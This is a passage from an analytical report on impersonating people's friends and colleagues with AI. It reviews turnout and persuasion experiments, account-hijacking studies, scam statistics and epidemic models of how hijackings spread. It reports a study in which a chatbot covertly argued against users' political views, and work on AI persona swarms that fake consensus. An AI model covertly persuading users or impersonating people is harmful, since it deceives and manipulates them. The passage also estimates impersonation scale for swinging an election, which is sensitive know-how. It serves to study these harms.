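Direct messages from friends seem to do much more. Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, analysed an experiment by Outvote, a phone app for reminding friends to vote. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, about 5,000 users queued contacts from their phones, and the app opened a text message to each contact in turn. In queues of five or more people, it skipped each contact with a probability of 5%, without telling the user. The skipped contacts were the control group.

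Because the app interfered so little, the data were messy. Many users gave up before they reached the end of a long queue, and some went back and messaged a friend whom the app had skipped. The researchers therefore divided the difference in turnout by the difference in how many people actually got a message:

*effect of a message = (turnout of contacts not skipped − turnout of skipped contacts) ÷ (share of contacts not skipped who got a message − share of skipped contacts who got one)*

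The researchers applied this to 27,464 people who had reliable voting records and were not too far down a queue. Turnout was 78.88% among people the app had not skipped and 75.86% among those it had, a difference of 3.02 points. Friends had messaged 42.7% of the first group and 17.3% of the second. Dividing the difference in turnout by the difference in the share messaged (0.254) gives an estimated effect of 11.9 points from a friend's message. Adjusting for 85 characteristics, such as age and past voting, lowered the estimate to 8.3 points, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 15.3. The range is wide partly because the control group had only 1,454 people.

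Even the low end of that range is a large effect for a text message. Schein and colleagues cite an average of 0.44 points for mass texts from organisations. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that texts increased turnout by 0.25 points in an experiment with 7.1 million people in the same 2018 election.

About 98% of the friends' messages were the app's standard text or a slight variation on it, so the friends contributed little beyond their names and phone numbers. An impersonator could send the same text without imitating anyone's style, as long as it seemed to come from the friend. Schein and colleagues did not measure how close the friends were, and they can't say whether the known sender, the personal appeal or a feeling of social pressure explains the messages' effect.

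Both experiments measured whether people voted, and changing whom they vote for is probably harder. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) gives the difficulty of mass persuasion as one reason generative AI mattered less in the 2024 elections than many had predicted. Its evidence includes an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Those messages came from campaigns, and the experiments with friends don't show whether friends would have more influence on that choice.

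### What AI achieves without a friend's name

An AI can be persuasive even as a stranger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human, without learning which. In three of the four experiments, the partner argued for a policy. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, whom the researchers paid to prepare. The AIs raised agreement with the policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 more than the debaters did.

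The AIs' advantage seems to have come from the volume of their replies. These averaged 294 words and began within a second, and the AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching.

To be believed, an AI posing as a friend would have to accept the same limits, because few people answer a text with 300 words in under a second. It would lose much of its advantage but could still argue about as well as a coached debater. It is unknown whether the friend's name would make up for the loss. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their pairs were strangers, and that the AIs might not beat persuaders people already know and trust.

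People in that study had agreed to a conversation, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that users had not agreed to. The researchers built a chatbot resembling commercial ones and had 3,160 registered voters use it for twelve weeks. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot began covertly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It did this for the remaining eight weeks. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

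The researchers then treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary ballot. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive scale showed a small change. The single open conversation shifted the vote by 21 points.

The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even though the researchers paid people to chat and added economic news to the platform to create more openings. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change more. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

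Someone impersonating a friend or relative might avoid the first problem, since a brother can bring up politics without waiting for an opening. The exchange might then be closer to the open conversation that produced a 21-point shift. But researchers paid people to take part in that conversation, and a brother who has never mentioned politics may arouse suspicion when he suddenly wants to discuss basic income.

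### Crowds of invented people

An influence campaign could also surround someone with new acquaintances instead of impersonating people they already know. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of such personas, which could map a social network, find a receptive community, settle in it and make a fringe opinion look like the common view. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this would work because people take their opinions from their peers more than from evidence. They also expect such groups to target individual voters, to mobilise them or discourage them from voting.

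*AI swarms could fake public consensus*, from City St George's, quotes co-author Andrea Baronchelli, who describes the danger as a shift from persuading people to manipulating what they see as normal. The Facebook data give this some support. Ordinary friends had no detectable effect on whether people voted, but did affect whether they clicked the "I Voted" button, which others could see. A crowd of weak acquaintances may therefore change what people say in public more easily than what they do in private.

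Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They note that when a Russian organisation ran a covert campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. Simon and Altay would expect other obstacles to remain, because voters have long-standing loyalties and more messages than they can read. Their paper *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Cheaper production reduces neither obstacle, though a message from a friend is at least likely to be read.

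It is also unclear how common such groups are. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), no one has yet shown that fully autonomous groups are in wide use, and in many campaigns that look similar, people direct the fake personas. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a field experiment on the forum site Reddit in which 34 AI personas posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. They tailored their replies to traits such as age and political orientation, which they inferred from each user's past posts. The personas were strangers to the people they answered, as is usual on such forums.

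### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had an AI pose as a participant's real friend to change an opinion or a vote. Wellyanto and colleagues had an AI imitate a man to his friends, but only to see whether they would recognise him.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants watched one AI try to persuade another. They changed their own attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded, and most when they had also had a friendly five-turn chat with it beforehand. Even a brief acquaintance may therefore add some influence, but this AI did not pretend to be anyone the participants knew.

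### Why influence may be harder than fraud

No experiment settles how influence compares with fraud, so the comparison rests on reasoning. A fraudster needs the victim to act only once, such as by making a bank transfer, and the victim usually discovers the deception too late for it to matter to the fraudster. Someone who wants to change an opinion needs the change to last, at least until the next vote.

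In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, against 7 pence for professional canvassers. The charity kept the money, but when the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on agreement had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

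The real friend can also expose the impersonation. If a forged message says that Anna has changed her mind about a referendum, the recipient may mention it the next time they talk, and Anna will say that she hasn't. Close friends seem to have the most influence, but they also talk most often, so the most useful people to impersonate are probably those whose impersonation would be discovered soonest. To keep up the false story for weeks, an impersonator would have to control the channels Anna uses.

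Political influence also requires deceiving many people, because one changed vote almost never decides anything, whereas a single successful fraud makes money. A campaign that impersonates thousands of people's friends gives thousands of people a chance to notice, and a single news report could warn the rest.

### A single message on the eve of a vote

These arguments are much weaker when the message has to work for only one day. A text that gets someone to the polls, or keeps her away with a false claim about the voting rules, only has to prompt one action before anyone finds out, as a fraud does. In 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Most people know that the president doesn't phone them personally, but a call from a friend would seem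 ordinary.

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, as Bond and colleagues point out. If forged texts worked as well as the genuine ones did in 2018, an operator could match that margin by reaching about 6,500 people who all favoured the same candidate. At the low end of Schein and colleagues' range, the operator would need to reach about 45,000. Forged texts would probably work less well, and each would require a friend's identity and some idea of the recipient's politics. But a government that wants a particular result doesn't have to make a profit on each target, so the cost of impersonation protects ordinary people less here than it does against fraudsters.

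The real friend may not undo the effect of an impersonation. If Anna learns that someone sent a reminder to vote in her name, she will probably say that voting is a good idea anyway. False claims can also influence people after they have been corrected. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fabricated videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. A denial from Anna should carry more weight than a fact-check, though nobody has tested that.

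Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome exposure, because news of manipulation also spreads confusion. A public warning about fake messages from friends means fewer victims for a fraudster, but it may help someone who wants people to distrust each other before an election, since messages from real friends will also look doubtful.

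## Real attacks, from hijacked accounts to reported crimes

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the targets and nobody lost any savings. Email providers, police forces and consumer agencies hold records of attacks by real criminals. These records show how attackers behave, but seldom whether they used AI. The most detailed ones date from 2011 to 2018, before language models could write a convincing email, so they show what criminals did with a stolen account when personalizing each message still took time.

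### Hijacked work accounts in 2018

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. The organisations were customers of Barracuda Networks, an email-security company that took part in the research. The team found 154 hijacked accounts, which had sent 1,902 phishing emails. Users had reported most of these, and the researchers' detector found the rest.

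The researchers included 23 of the organisations because there were already reports of such attacks on them. Of the 69 organisations they picked at random, ten (14%) had at least one attack within seven months. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 8% to 25%.

The researchers could not see who typed a password into a phishing site, so they counted an attack as successful if a recipient's account soon began sending phishing emails and the two attacks were clearly related, for example because they used the same subject line or website. By this test, 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to the hijacking of at least 23 more, or about one new account for every seven.

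This is probably an underestimate, because the test misses stolen accounts that the attacker didn't use for phishing and recipients outside the organisation, who made up 59% of the total. The test could also overcount if an attacker had stolen both accounts separately.

Even so, the attackers gained only about one account for every 1,800 of the 41,740 people they emailed in the same organisations as the hijacked accounts. The researchers' median of one per 542 can only describe the 17 attackers who succeeded, since the median for all 154 would be zero. Evidently, far fewer people fall for an email from a real colleague's address than fell for one using a friend's name in the Indiana experiment, probably because the colleague is often a stranger from another department and the message is generic.

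### Why so few attackers used what they had

To find out how much attackers used the relationships recorded in a hijacked mailbox, Ho and colleagues compared the recipients of each attack with the people the owner had emailed in the previous 30 days.

| Whom the attacker wrote to | Hijacked accounts |
|---|---|
| Many people with little connection to the owner | 63 (41%) |
| Colleagues throughout the organisation | 39 (25%) |
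| Other organisations in the same industry | 2 (1%) |
| At least a third of the owner's recent contacts | 44 (29%) |
| Unclear | 6 (4%) |

Fewer than a third of the attackers concentrated on people the account's owner knew. The researchers sorted the attacks into 180 incidents, and only 13 (7%) used a topic specific to the recipient or the organisation, such as the company's 25th anniversary. In three incidents, the emails addressed the recipient by name. Nearly all the rest used one of two pretexts, a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account.

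Ho and colleagues suggest that generic emails may have worked well enough that tailoring wasn't worth the trouble. They also suggest that ordinary phishers may have moved to hijacked accounts because filters and wary users were stopping emails from outside. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't distinguish between them.

Herley's argument about effort fits the first one. Almost all of these attackers wrote to more than 100 people. At the ten minutes per email that Heiding and colleagues measured for writing by hand, 100 tailored emails would take nearly 17 hours, and the account's owner may notice the theft and reset the password before then. A model that writes the emails in minutes would remove both obstacles, so the 7% is a poor guide to what attackers with a model would do.

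Recipients replied to 107 of the hijacked accounts, in some cases to ask whether the email was genuine, and 27 attackers wrote back to reassure them. Another 21 didn't write back but deleted the evidence from the owner's mailbox within seconds. Answering a reply takes effort too, but the attacker spends it on someone who has already shown interest. A language model could also take over these conversations, and the chat experiments suggest it could often keep them going for a few minutes.

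The 7% may also be too low for 2018 itself, because users and detectors are more likely to notice an email sent to hundreds of people than a convincing one sent to a single colleague. The study could have missed an attacker who read the mailbox carefully and wrote to one person in the finance department.

### The human hijackers at Google

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied criminals who broke into Google accounts by hand between 2011 and 2014. These attacks were rare, at about nine per million active users a day, and the hijackers seemed to treat them as a job. The researchers briefly observed five of them, who started work at the same hour, took a one-hour lunch break together and were mostly inactive at weekends.

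Hijackers spent about three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, usually by searching the mail for terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank". If it was, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes reading the mail and looking for ways to make money. The researchers examined 200 fraudulent messages from such accounts. About 65% were attempts to get money from the recipients, and 35% were phishing.

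In a typical plea for money, the hijacker posed as the account's owner and claimed to have been mugged on holiday and to need a loan to get home. The hijacker often added that the thieves had taken the phone, so that friends wouldn't try to call. Hijackers adjusted the story to the owner's gender and location but usually sent the same text to many people. In 6% of cases they wrote to fewer than ten people, and those messages tended to be more personal. Bursztein and colleagues think some gangs expected these messages to be worth the extra time.

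The hijackers had to work quickly, because half of the owners who recovered their accounts did so in less than 13 hours. Some hijackers diverted replies to a new account with a nearly identical address, so that they could keep writing to friends who had answered the plea even after the owner regained control. In late 2012, 26% of hijacked accounts had a reply address that the hijacker had set up.

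### How much likelier contacts were to be hijacked

Bursztein and colleagues also followed 3,000 contacts of hijacked accounts and 3,000 randomly chosen active users for 60 days. Hijackers broke into the contacts' accounts 36 times as often.

The 36-fold ratio is imprecise. At nine hijackings per million users a day, one would expect only one or two among 3,000 random users in 60 days. Thirty-six times that is about 58, or roughly 2% of the contacts. The researchers didn't publish the counts, but a ratio based on one or two cases could easily have come out at 20 or 100. Even so, the difference between dozens of cases and one or two is far too large to be due to chance.

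Friendship probably explains much of the gap, since the researchers saw hijackers sending phishing emails to the contacts. But the gap alone doesn't prove that hijackers reached the contacts through their friends' names. People who know each other often share an employer or a university, and a hijacker can phish a whole university without knowing who its members' friends are. In another of the study's samples, more than 99% of the email addresses that victims entered on phishing pages belonged to educational institutions.

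Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Consequences of Connectivity*, found a similar pattern on Twitter. They identified 14 million accounts that criminals had hijacked during ten months of 2013 and grouped them into about 2,600 outbreaks. In 88% of the outbreaks, some of the victims were connected to each other on Twitter.

A user with one hijacked neighbour had about a 0.1% chance of becoming a victim of the same outbreak, and a user with 20 had about a 1% chance. If every neighbour had added the same separate risk, 20 would have meant nearly 2%, so each additional neighbour seems to have added somewhat less risk. This tenfold increase compares users with many hijacked neighbours to users with one, so it isn't comparable with Google's figure of 36, which compares contacts to random users.

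Thomas and colleagues warn that friends may also have lost their passwords in the same data breach, or through emails that don't appear in Twitter's records. Also, about 27% of the victims fell for schemes that promised more followers, and some may have handed over their logins willingly. In these schemes, a friend's hijacked account worked as an advertisement, and the criminal didn't need to pretend to be the friend in conversation.

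The Twitter data also show harm to the owners of hijacked accounts. After the hijacking, 57% of them lost followers, compared with 18% of random users, and 21% never tweeted again, compared with 3%. The researchers could not establish that the hijacking caused this, but people would probably unfollow a friend whose account sent them spam.

### Messaging apps in 2026

Much of this crime has since moved to messaging apps, where a stolen account gives the attacker a list of recent chats to choose from. Hong Kong's computer emergency response team received 5,305 phishing reports in the first half of 2026, according to IntelFusions' *Chat app scams now outnumber bank scams in Hong Kong* (2026). In 1,435 of them, attackers posed as WhatsApp to steal accounts, which they can then use to impersonate the owners.

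In Singapore, attackers also steal accounts by posing as the victim's friends. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Social Media Impersonation Scams Arising From Compromised Whatsapp Accounts* (2026) describes a message from a known contact asking for a login code supposedly sent to the wrong person. Anyone who forwards the code loses the account, and the scammers then ask that person's contacts for emergency loans. The request works because forwarding a code seems like a much smaller favour than lending money.

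The Singapore Police Force has published figures for three periods. The first set comes from its *Police Advisory On Social Media Impersonation Scams Involving Whatsapp* (2023) and the last from AsiaOne's *Scammers posing as friends and family hijack WhatsApp accounts to seek loans* (2026). Amounts are in Singapore dollars.

| Period | Reported victims or cases | Losses | Average loss | Per day |
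|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 November 2023 | 237 | $606,000 | $2,600 | 18 |
| 1 April to 8 May 2026 | 52 | $46,000 | $900 | 1.4 |
| September to 21 October 2026 | 128 | $249,000 | $1,900 | 2.5 |

These figures don't show a surge in such scams as language models improved, but they can't establish a trend in either direction. The 2023 figure covers impersonation on social media in general, while the later ones cover only hijacked WhatsApp accounts. Police also tend to issue warnings during a wave of scams, so the periods covered are not typical.

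One case shows how scammers can pick targets without any software. After a Singaporean man named Lu passed on a code, scammers messaged 30 to 40 people he knew. They started with friends and relatives he regularly exchanged "good morning" messages with, Lu told ARY News (*Singaporean man's WhatsApp hacked; scammers loot thousands from contacts*). Four people, including his sister, lost their accounts, and three victims transferred S$1,000 each.

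That is about one account for every nine people contacted, compared with one per 1,800 colleagues in Ho et al.'s data. Lu's case is in the news because it went badly for his family, so the true average is surely lower. But unlike most of the 2018 attackers, the scammers chose close contacts and asked for something specific.

The scammers used "good morning" messages as a simple way to estimate tie strength, which Gilbert and Karahalios estimated from 67 predictors. A stranger would have to infer the same information from public posts, but the scammers could see it in Lu's chat list.

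Takeovers also happen on a much larger scale. According to Mid-Day's *WhatsApp scam alert* (2026), India's national cybercrime centre said in August that it had protected more than 10,000 people from a single campaign, in which attackers took over WhatsApp accounts with malicious files disguised as account statements. That figure doesn't show how many accounts the attackers took or how many of the owners' friends they cheated.

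### Officials and their contacts

In May 2025 the FBI warned that attackers had been impersonating senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials and their contacts. In December the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced the activity back to 2023 and added relatives and personal acquaintances to the list of targets.

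The attackers typically sent a text, chatted about a subject the target knew well and almost immediately proposed moving to an encrypted app. There they might offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. Some asked for money, while others asked for a code that would give them the target's contact list or for an introduction to someone the target knew.

With the last two requests, the attackers got targets to tell them who knows whom, which researchers have estimated from posts and likes. People also have no obvious reason to suspect a newcomer introduced by a real acquaintance. The FBI warned that attackers could use stolen contact details to impersonate the target's contacts.

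Only part of this campaign counts as acquaintance impersonation. An official's brother knows the official's voice and habits, but a state employee who gets a message that appears to come from a cabinet member may never have met them and responds to their rank. The FBI doesn't give separate figures for the two groups. Vicens (2025) reports in *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* that the FBI did not immediately say how many people had received messages when it published the first warning.

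The evidence that the attackers used AI is probably stronger here than in most family cases. Senior officials have hours of recorded speech online, so cloning their voices is easy. And a voice message, unlike a live phone call, leaves a file that investigators can examine. But the FBI didn't explain how it established that the voices were synthetic.

### Video calls at work

The best-known case involving colleagues happened at Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with people who looked like the officer and several other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million), and discovered the fraud when he later checked with head office.

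Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from existing footage, and that the figures on screen gave instructions without really conversing. The fraudsters therefore avoided live conversation, the hardest part of an imitation, as phone scammers do when they sob only a few phrases. Showing several familiar faces at once also made it look as if other colleagues had already accepted the request.

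The case is much better evidence of AI use than a phone call would be, because an actor can imitate a voice but can't easily look like several people the victim has met. The police still had to rely largely on the victim's account of the call.

The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies' Senior Executives On WhatsApp* (2026) describes scammers who set up accounts with the names and public photos of company bosses. In some cases, they put victims on Zoom calls with people posing as executives or investors. The police had counted ten cases since January 2025, with losses totalling S$13.5 million. The average loss of S$1.35 million was about 700 times that of a loan scam from a hijacked WhatsApp account in the autumn of 2026.

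With that much at stake, the fraudster can spend weeks on one target. Cheap models matter less in such cases than in frauds on ordinary families, because the proceeds would have covered the cost of the labour anyway. Here, models make it possible to produce a passable face or voice.

### A kidnapping call in Arizona

Family-emergency calls are much harder to assess. In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter, Briana, crying. A man then demanded a $1 million ransom, which he later lowered to $50,000. People nearby called the emergency services and DeStefano's husband, and within minutes the family knew that Briana, who was on a ski trip, was safe. DeStefano paid nothing, and in June 2023 she told a US Senate subcommittee about the call.

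DeStefano was certain that the voice was her daughter's, down to the way she cried. But her certainty doesn't establish where the voice came from, since listeners in the experiments sometimes thought two different real people were the same person. She heard only a few phrases, and the sobbing and the threat kept her from calmly comparing the voice with her memory of her daughter's.

According to DeStefano's testimony, someone suggested that the caller was using AI while he was still on the line. Another mother, who had called the emergency services, came back and told her that they knew of a scam that copied relatives' voices. The dispatcher had not heard the call and was guessing from other reports. The guess may well have been right, but later news stories often presented it as fact.

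The available recordings of the daughter's voice don't settle whether it was cloned either. DeStefano said that her daughter had no public social media accounts with her voice, but had given a few interviews about sport and school. Those would have been enough to clone her voice, but the caller would have had to find them and connect them with the mother's phone number, and he had no known reason to choose this family. He would have needed none of this if a real girl had cried convincingly on the call.

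A recording of the Arizona call could help distinguish the two explanations, because experts could check it for traces of synthesis, although a phone line removes some of them. No recording has become public. Police could also find cloning software or the audio files on a suspect's computer.

### The official counts

Police and consumer agencies have counted many more cases than journalists could examine. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects public reports of online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of them as related to AI. These made up 2.2% of the complaints but accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total.

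The FBI adds the label "AI-related" to complaints in its ordinary categories, such as extortion or investment fraud. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the count covers complaints that contained references to AI. On that basis, the total could include a fake investment fund that merely advertised an "AI trading robot" and leave out a scam that used a voice clone the victim never suspected. Del Mastro's case would count only if her complaint mentioned AI.

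Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, not from impersonation of friends or relatives. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves about $261 million of the $893 million total for everything else, including scammers posing as lovers, employers, bosses and grandchildren. AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes that the total includes "family in distress" calls made with cloned voices and that older adults lost $352 million of it, but neither figure shows how much was lost to those calls alone.

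The FTC's system is somewhat more relevant, because it sorts impostors by whom they pretend to be. In 2022 it received more than 36,000 reports of people posing as friends or relatives. Over 5,100 of these scams took place by phone, with losses of about $11 million, FTC officials told *The Washington Post* in 2023. That is about $2,200 per phone scam, a useful baseline from before voice cloning was widespread. But these reports don't show what methods the impostors used.

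The two agencies' totals also overlap, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI's centre. Adding them together would count some victims twice.

### Why a victim's report can't identify a clone

Most of these statistics rely on what victims heard. A mother who was convinced she heard her daughter on the phone can't tell from that alone whether the voice was a clone or an actress. If she later learns from the news that scammers clone voices, she may well conclude that the voice was cloned.

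Victims probably often mistake human impersonators for AI. Players in the online listening game often took real voices for fakes, even though nobody had stolen money from them. Victims also have a motive to blame AI, since being fooled by advanced software is less embarrassing than being fooled by a stranger's acting. These mistakes make the count of AI crimes too high.

Under-reporting makes the figures for AI-related crime too low. Many victims never go to the police, out of shame or because they expect no help. Others report the crime without realising that a model wrote the messages. The FBI says the AI figures could be understated, according to iTnews.

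These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different numbers. In an invented example, 10,000 people lose money to callers posing as relatives. Of those calls, 2,000 use cloned voices and 8,000 use human actors. One victim in ten reports the crime. Suppose victims blame AI at the same rate that players in the listening game called voices fake, about 65% for voices from modern systems and 36% for real ones.

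| Invented figures | Real crimes | Reported | Reports that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a cloned voice | 2,000 | 200 | 131 |
| Calls with an actor | 8,000 | 800 | 287 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 418 |

The police would count 418 AI crimes when there were 2,000. But 42% of the reports would mention AI, when only 20% of the calls used it. Fewer than a third of the reports that mentioned AI would involve a clone. Real victims may behave quite differently from players in a game, but the example shows how the same reports can understate the number of AI crimes and overstate AI's share of all the crimes.

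The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, over seven times the reported figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure, so it seems to have applied the same multiplier to both. If so, the correction for under-reporting also multiplied any losses that victims wrongly blamed on AI, and the $6.3 billion adds no new evidence about how often criminals use AI.

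Year-on-year comparisons will also be hard to interpret. The FBI's first published AI count covers 2025. If the number doubles for 2026, criminals may have used more AI, or victims may have heard more about it. The growing distrust of real voices seen in the listening game would probably lead more victims to mention AI even if criminals changed nothing.

### What AI companies have reported

AI companies can sometimes see what victims can't, because they can read what criminals ask their models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have found and stopped.

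In June 2025 OpenAI described a network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages offering people easy online work. Victims then had to pay to receive their supposed earnings. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a bot on the messaging app Telegram that helped its users run romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month and offered several models, including Claude, which it recommended for its emotional intelligence.

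OpenAI's February 2026 report described scammers who posed as real lawyers to people who had already lost money to fraud, and a fake dating agency that targeted Indonesian men. In all of these cases, the model helped criminals pose as strangers or as professionals the victims had never met, not as a particular friend or relative.

These cases fit Herley's reasoning about the effort that attacks require. A scammer can use the same invented girlfriend or employer on thousands of people, but impersonating someone's sister requires research into her family and works only on them. Criminals who can already make money with invented strangers have little reason to impersonate real people until doing so takes almost no extra work.

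Chatbot companies are badly placed to notice people using their products to impersonate acquaintances. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a short text to a parent about a lost phone, or to match the style of a few messages, looks like an ordinary user. Cloned voices mostly come from other companies. Chatbot companies also decide which cases to publish, and they may prefer large networks to a single fraudster with a stolen phone.

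OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. Because a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more losses than it causes. It also leaves out criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company sees their requests.

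## Models of how impersonation spreads through contacts

The scammers who took over Lu's WhatsApp account in Singapore then took over the accounts of four of his contacts. If each of those had led to four more, and so on, ten rounds would have produced over a million hijacked accounts. Singapore's police counted 128 cases in about seven weeks, so most chains must die out early. Epidemic models explain why, and show roughly how much better attackers would have to get for the chains to keep growing.

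### Two ways for an attack to grow

If an attacker already knows who knows whom, perhaps from public profiles, and messages each of these people in a friend's name, his gains grow roughly in proportion to the number of messages. The attack ends when he stops sending them. Automation lets him afford more messages, at three cents each in the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, but his victims don't help him reach others. Most fraud by impersonation probably grows this way, because a victim who sends money usually gives the scammer nothing that would help him impersonate someone else.

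An attack can spread like an infection only if each victim also gives the attacker a new account, contact list or voice sample. A hijacked messaging account can provide all three, with the voice samples coming from recorded messages the owner's friends have sent. The attacker then doesn't need to know beforehand who knows whom, because he learns this from each account he hijacks.

Asking a stolen account's contacts for money can limit how far the impersonation spreads. A friend who gets a request for S$1,000 may phone the account's owner, who then learns about the theft and warns everyone else. A request for a login code arouses less suspicion but earns nothing by itself. The attacker therefore has to decide when to stop collecting accounts and start asking for money.

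### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further accounts that one hijacked account causes to be hijacked. If R is above 1, each round of hijackings tends to be larger than the last until the attacker runs out of new people. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and the chain ends. *Time Evolution of the Spread of Diseases with a General Infectivity Profile* (2010) gives a formula for diseases that pass along a network of contacts, which works for accounts too:

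*R = T × (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) ÷ ⟨k⟩*

Here k is the number of contacts a person has, and T is the chance that an attacker who controls one account takes over a particular contact's account. Angle brackets mean averages, so ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the square of that number.

The part of the formula after T is the average number of further contacts in an account that the attacker reached through another account. Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* explains why this differs from the ordinary average. Someone with 40 contacts is on 40 people's lists, so a chain is 40 times as likely to reach her as someone with a single contact. The formula also subtracts one contact, the person through whom the attacker arrived.

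If people have 10 contacts on average and the ties between them are random, ⟨k²⟩ is 110. The attacker then finds on average (110 − 10) ÷ 10 = 10 further contacts in each account, and R reaches 1 when T is 10%.

Suppose instead that one person in ten has 40 contacts and everyone else has six or seven. The average is still 10, but ⟨k²⟩ is about 200. The attacker finds an average of 19 further contacts per account, and R reaches 1 when T is only 5.3%. The well-connected tenth holds 40% of all ties, so the attacker often reaches them, and each of them leads to 39 other people.

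Newman also derives the average size of a chain that starts with one randomly chosen person and dies out:

*average chain = 1 + T × ⟨k⟩ ÷ (1 − R)*

The table applies this to the two invented populations.

| Chance of taking over each contact (T) | Random ties: R | Random ties: accounts lost per chain | Unequal ties: R | Unequal ties: accounts lost per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
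| 5% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.95 | 11 |
| 9% | 0.90 | 10 | 1.71 | no fixed limit |

The two populations are almost equally safe at 2%, but at 5% the chains are more than five times as long in the population with unequal ties. A somewhat more convincing imitation may therefore matter little far from the threshold and a great deal close to it.

In theory the threshold can disappear. In a power-law network, the share of people with k contacts is proportional to k^−γ, so a few people have very many contacts. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains that if γ is below 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, and even a barely contagious disease can spread. Real people have a limited number of contacts, so the threshold would be very low but not zero.

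T depends on time as well as on how easily people are fooled. Newman writes it as T = 1 − e^(−rτ), where r is the rate of contacts that would pass on the infection and τ is how long a person stays infectious. For a hijacked account, τ is the time until the owner gets it back. If T is 10% when an attacker has 13 hours, it falls to about 5% when he has 6.5. Language models raise T by letting an attacker approach and answer more people in the same number of hours.

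Both r and τ vary from person to person, and Newman replaced the individual chances with their average. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* found that this shortcut gives the correct threshold, which is what matters here.

### An estimate from hijacked work accounts

The best data for estimating R come from Ho and colleagues, who found that 11% of hijacked work accounts led to the hijacking of at least one more. If the number of further accounts hijacked through each one follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, as rare, independent events usually do, the share of accounts that lead to no others is e^(−R). That share was 89%, so R is about 0.12.

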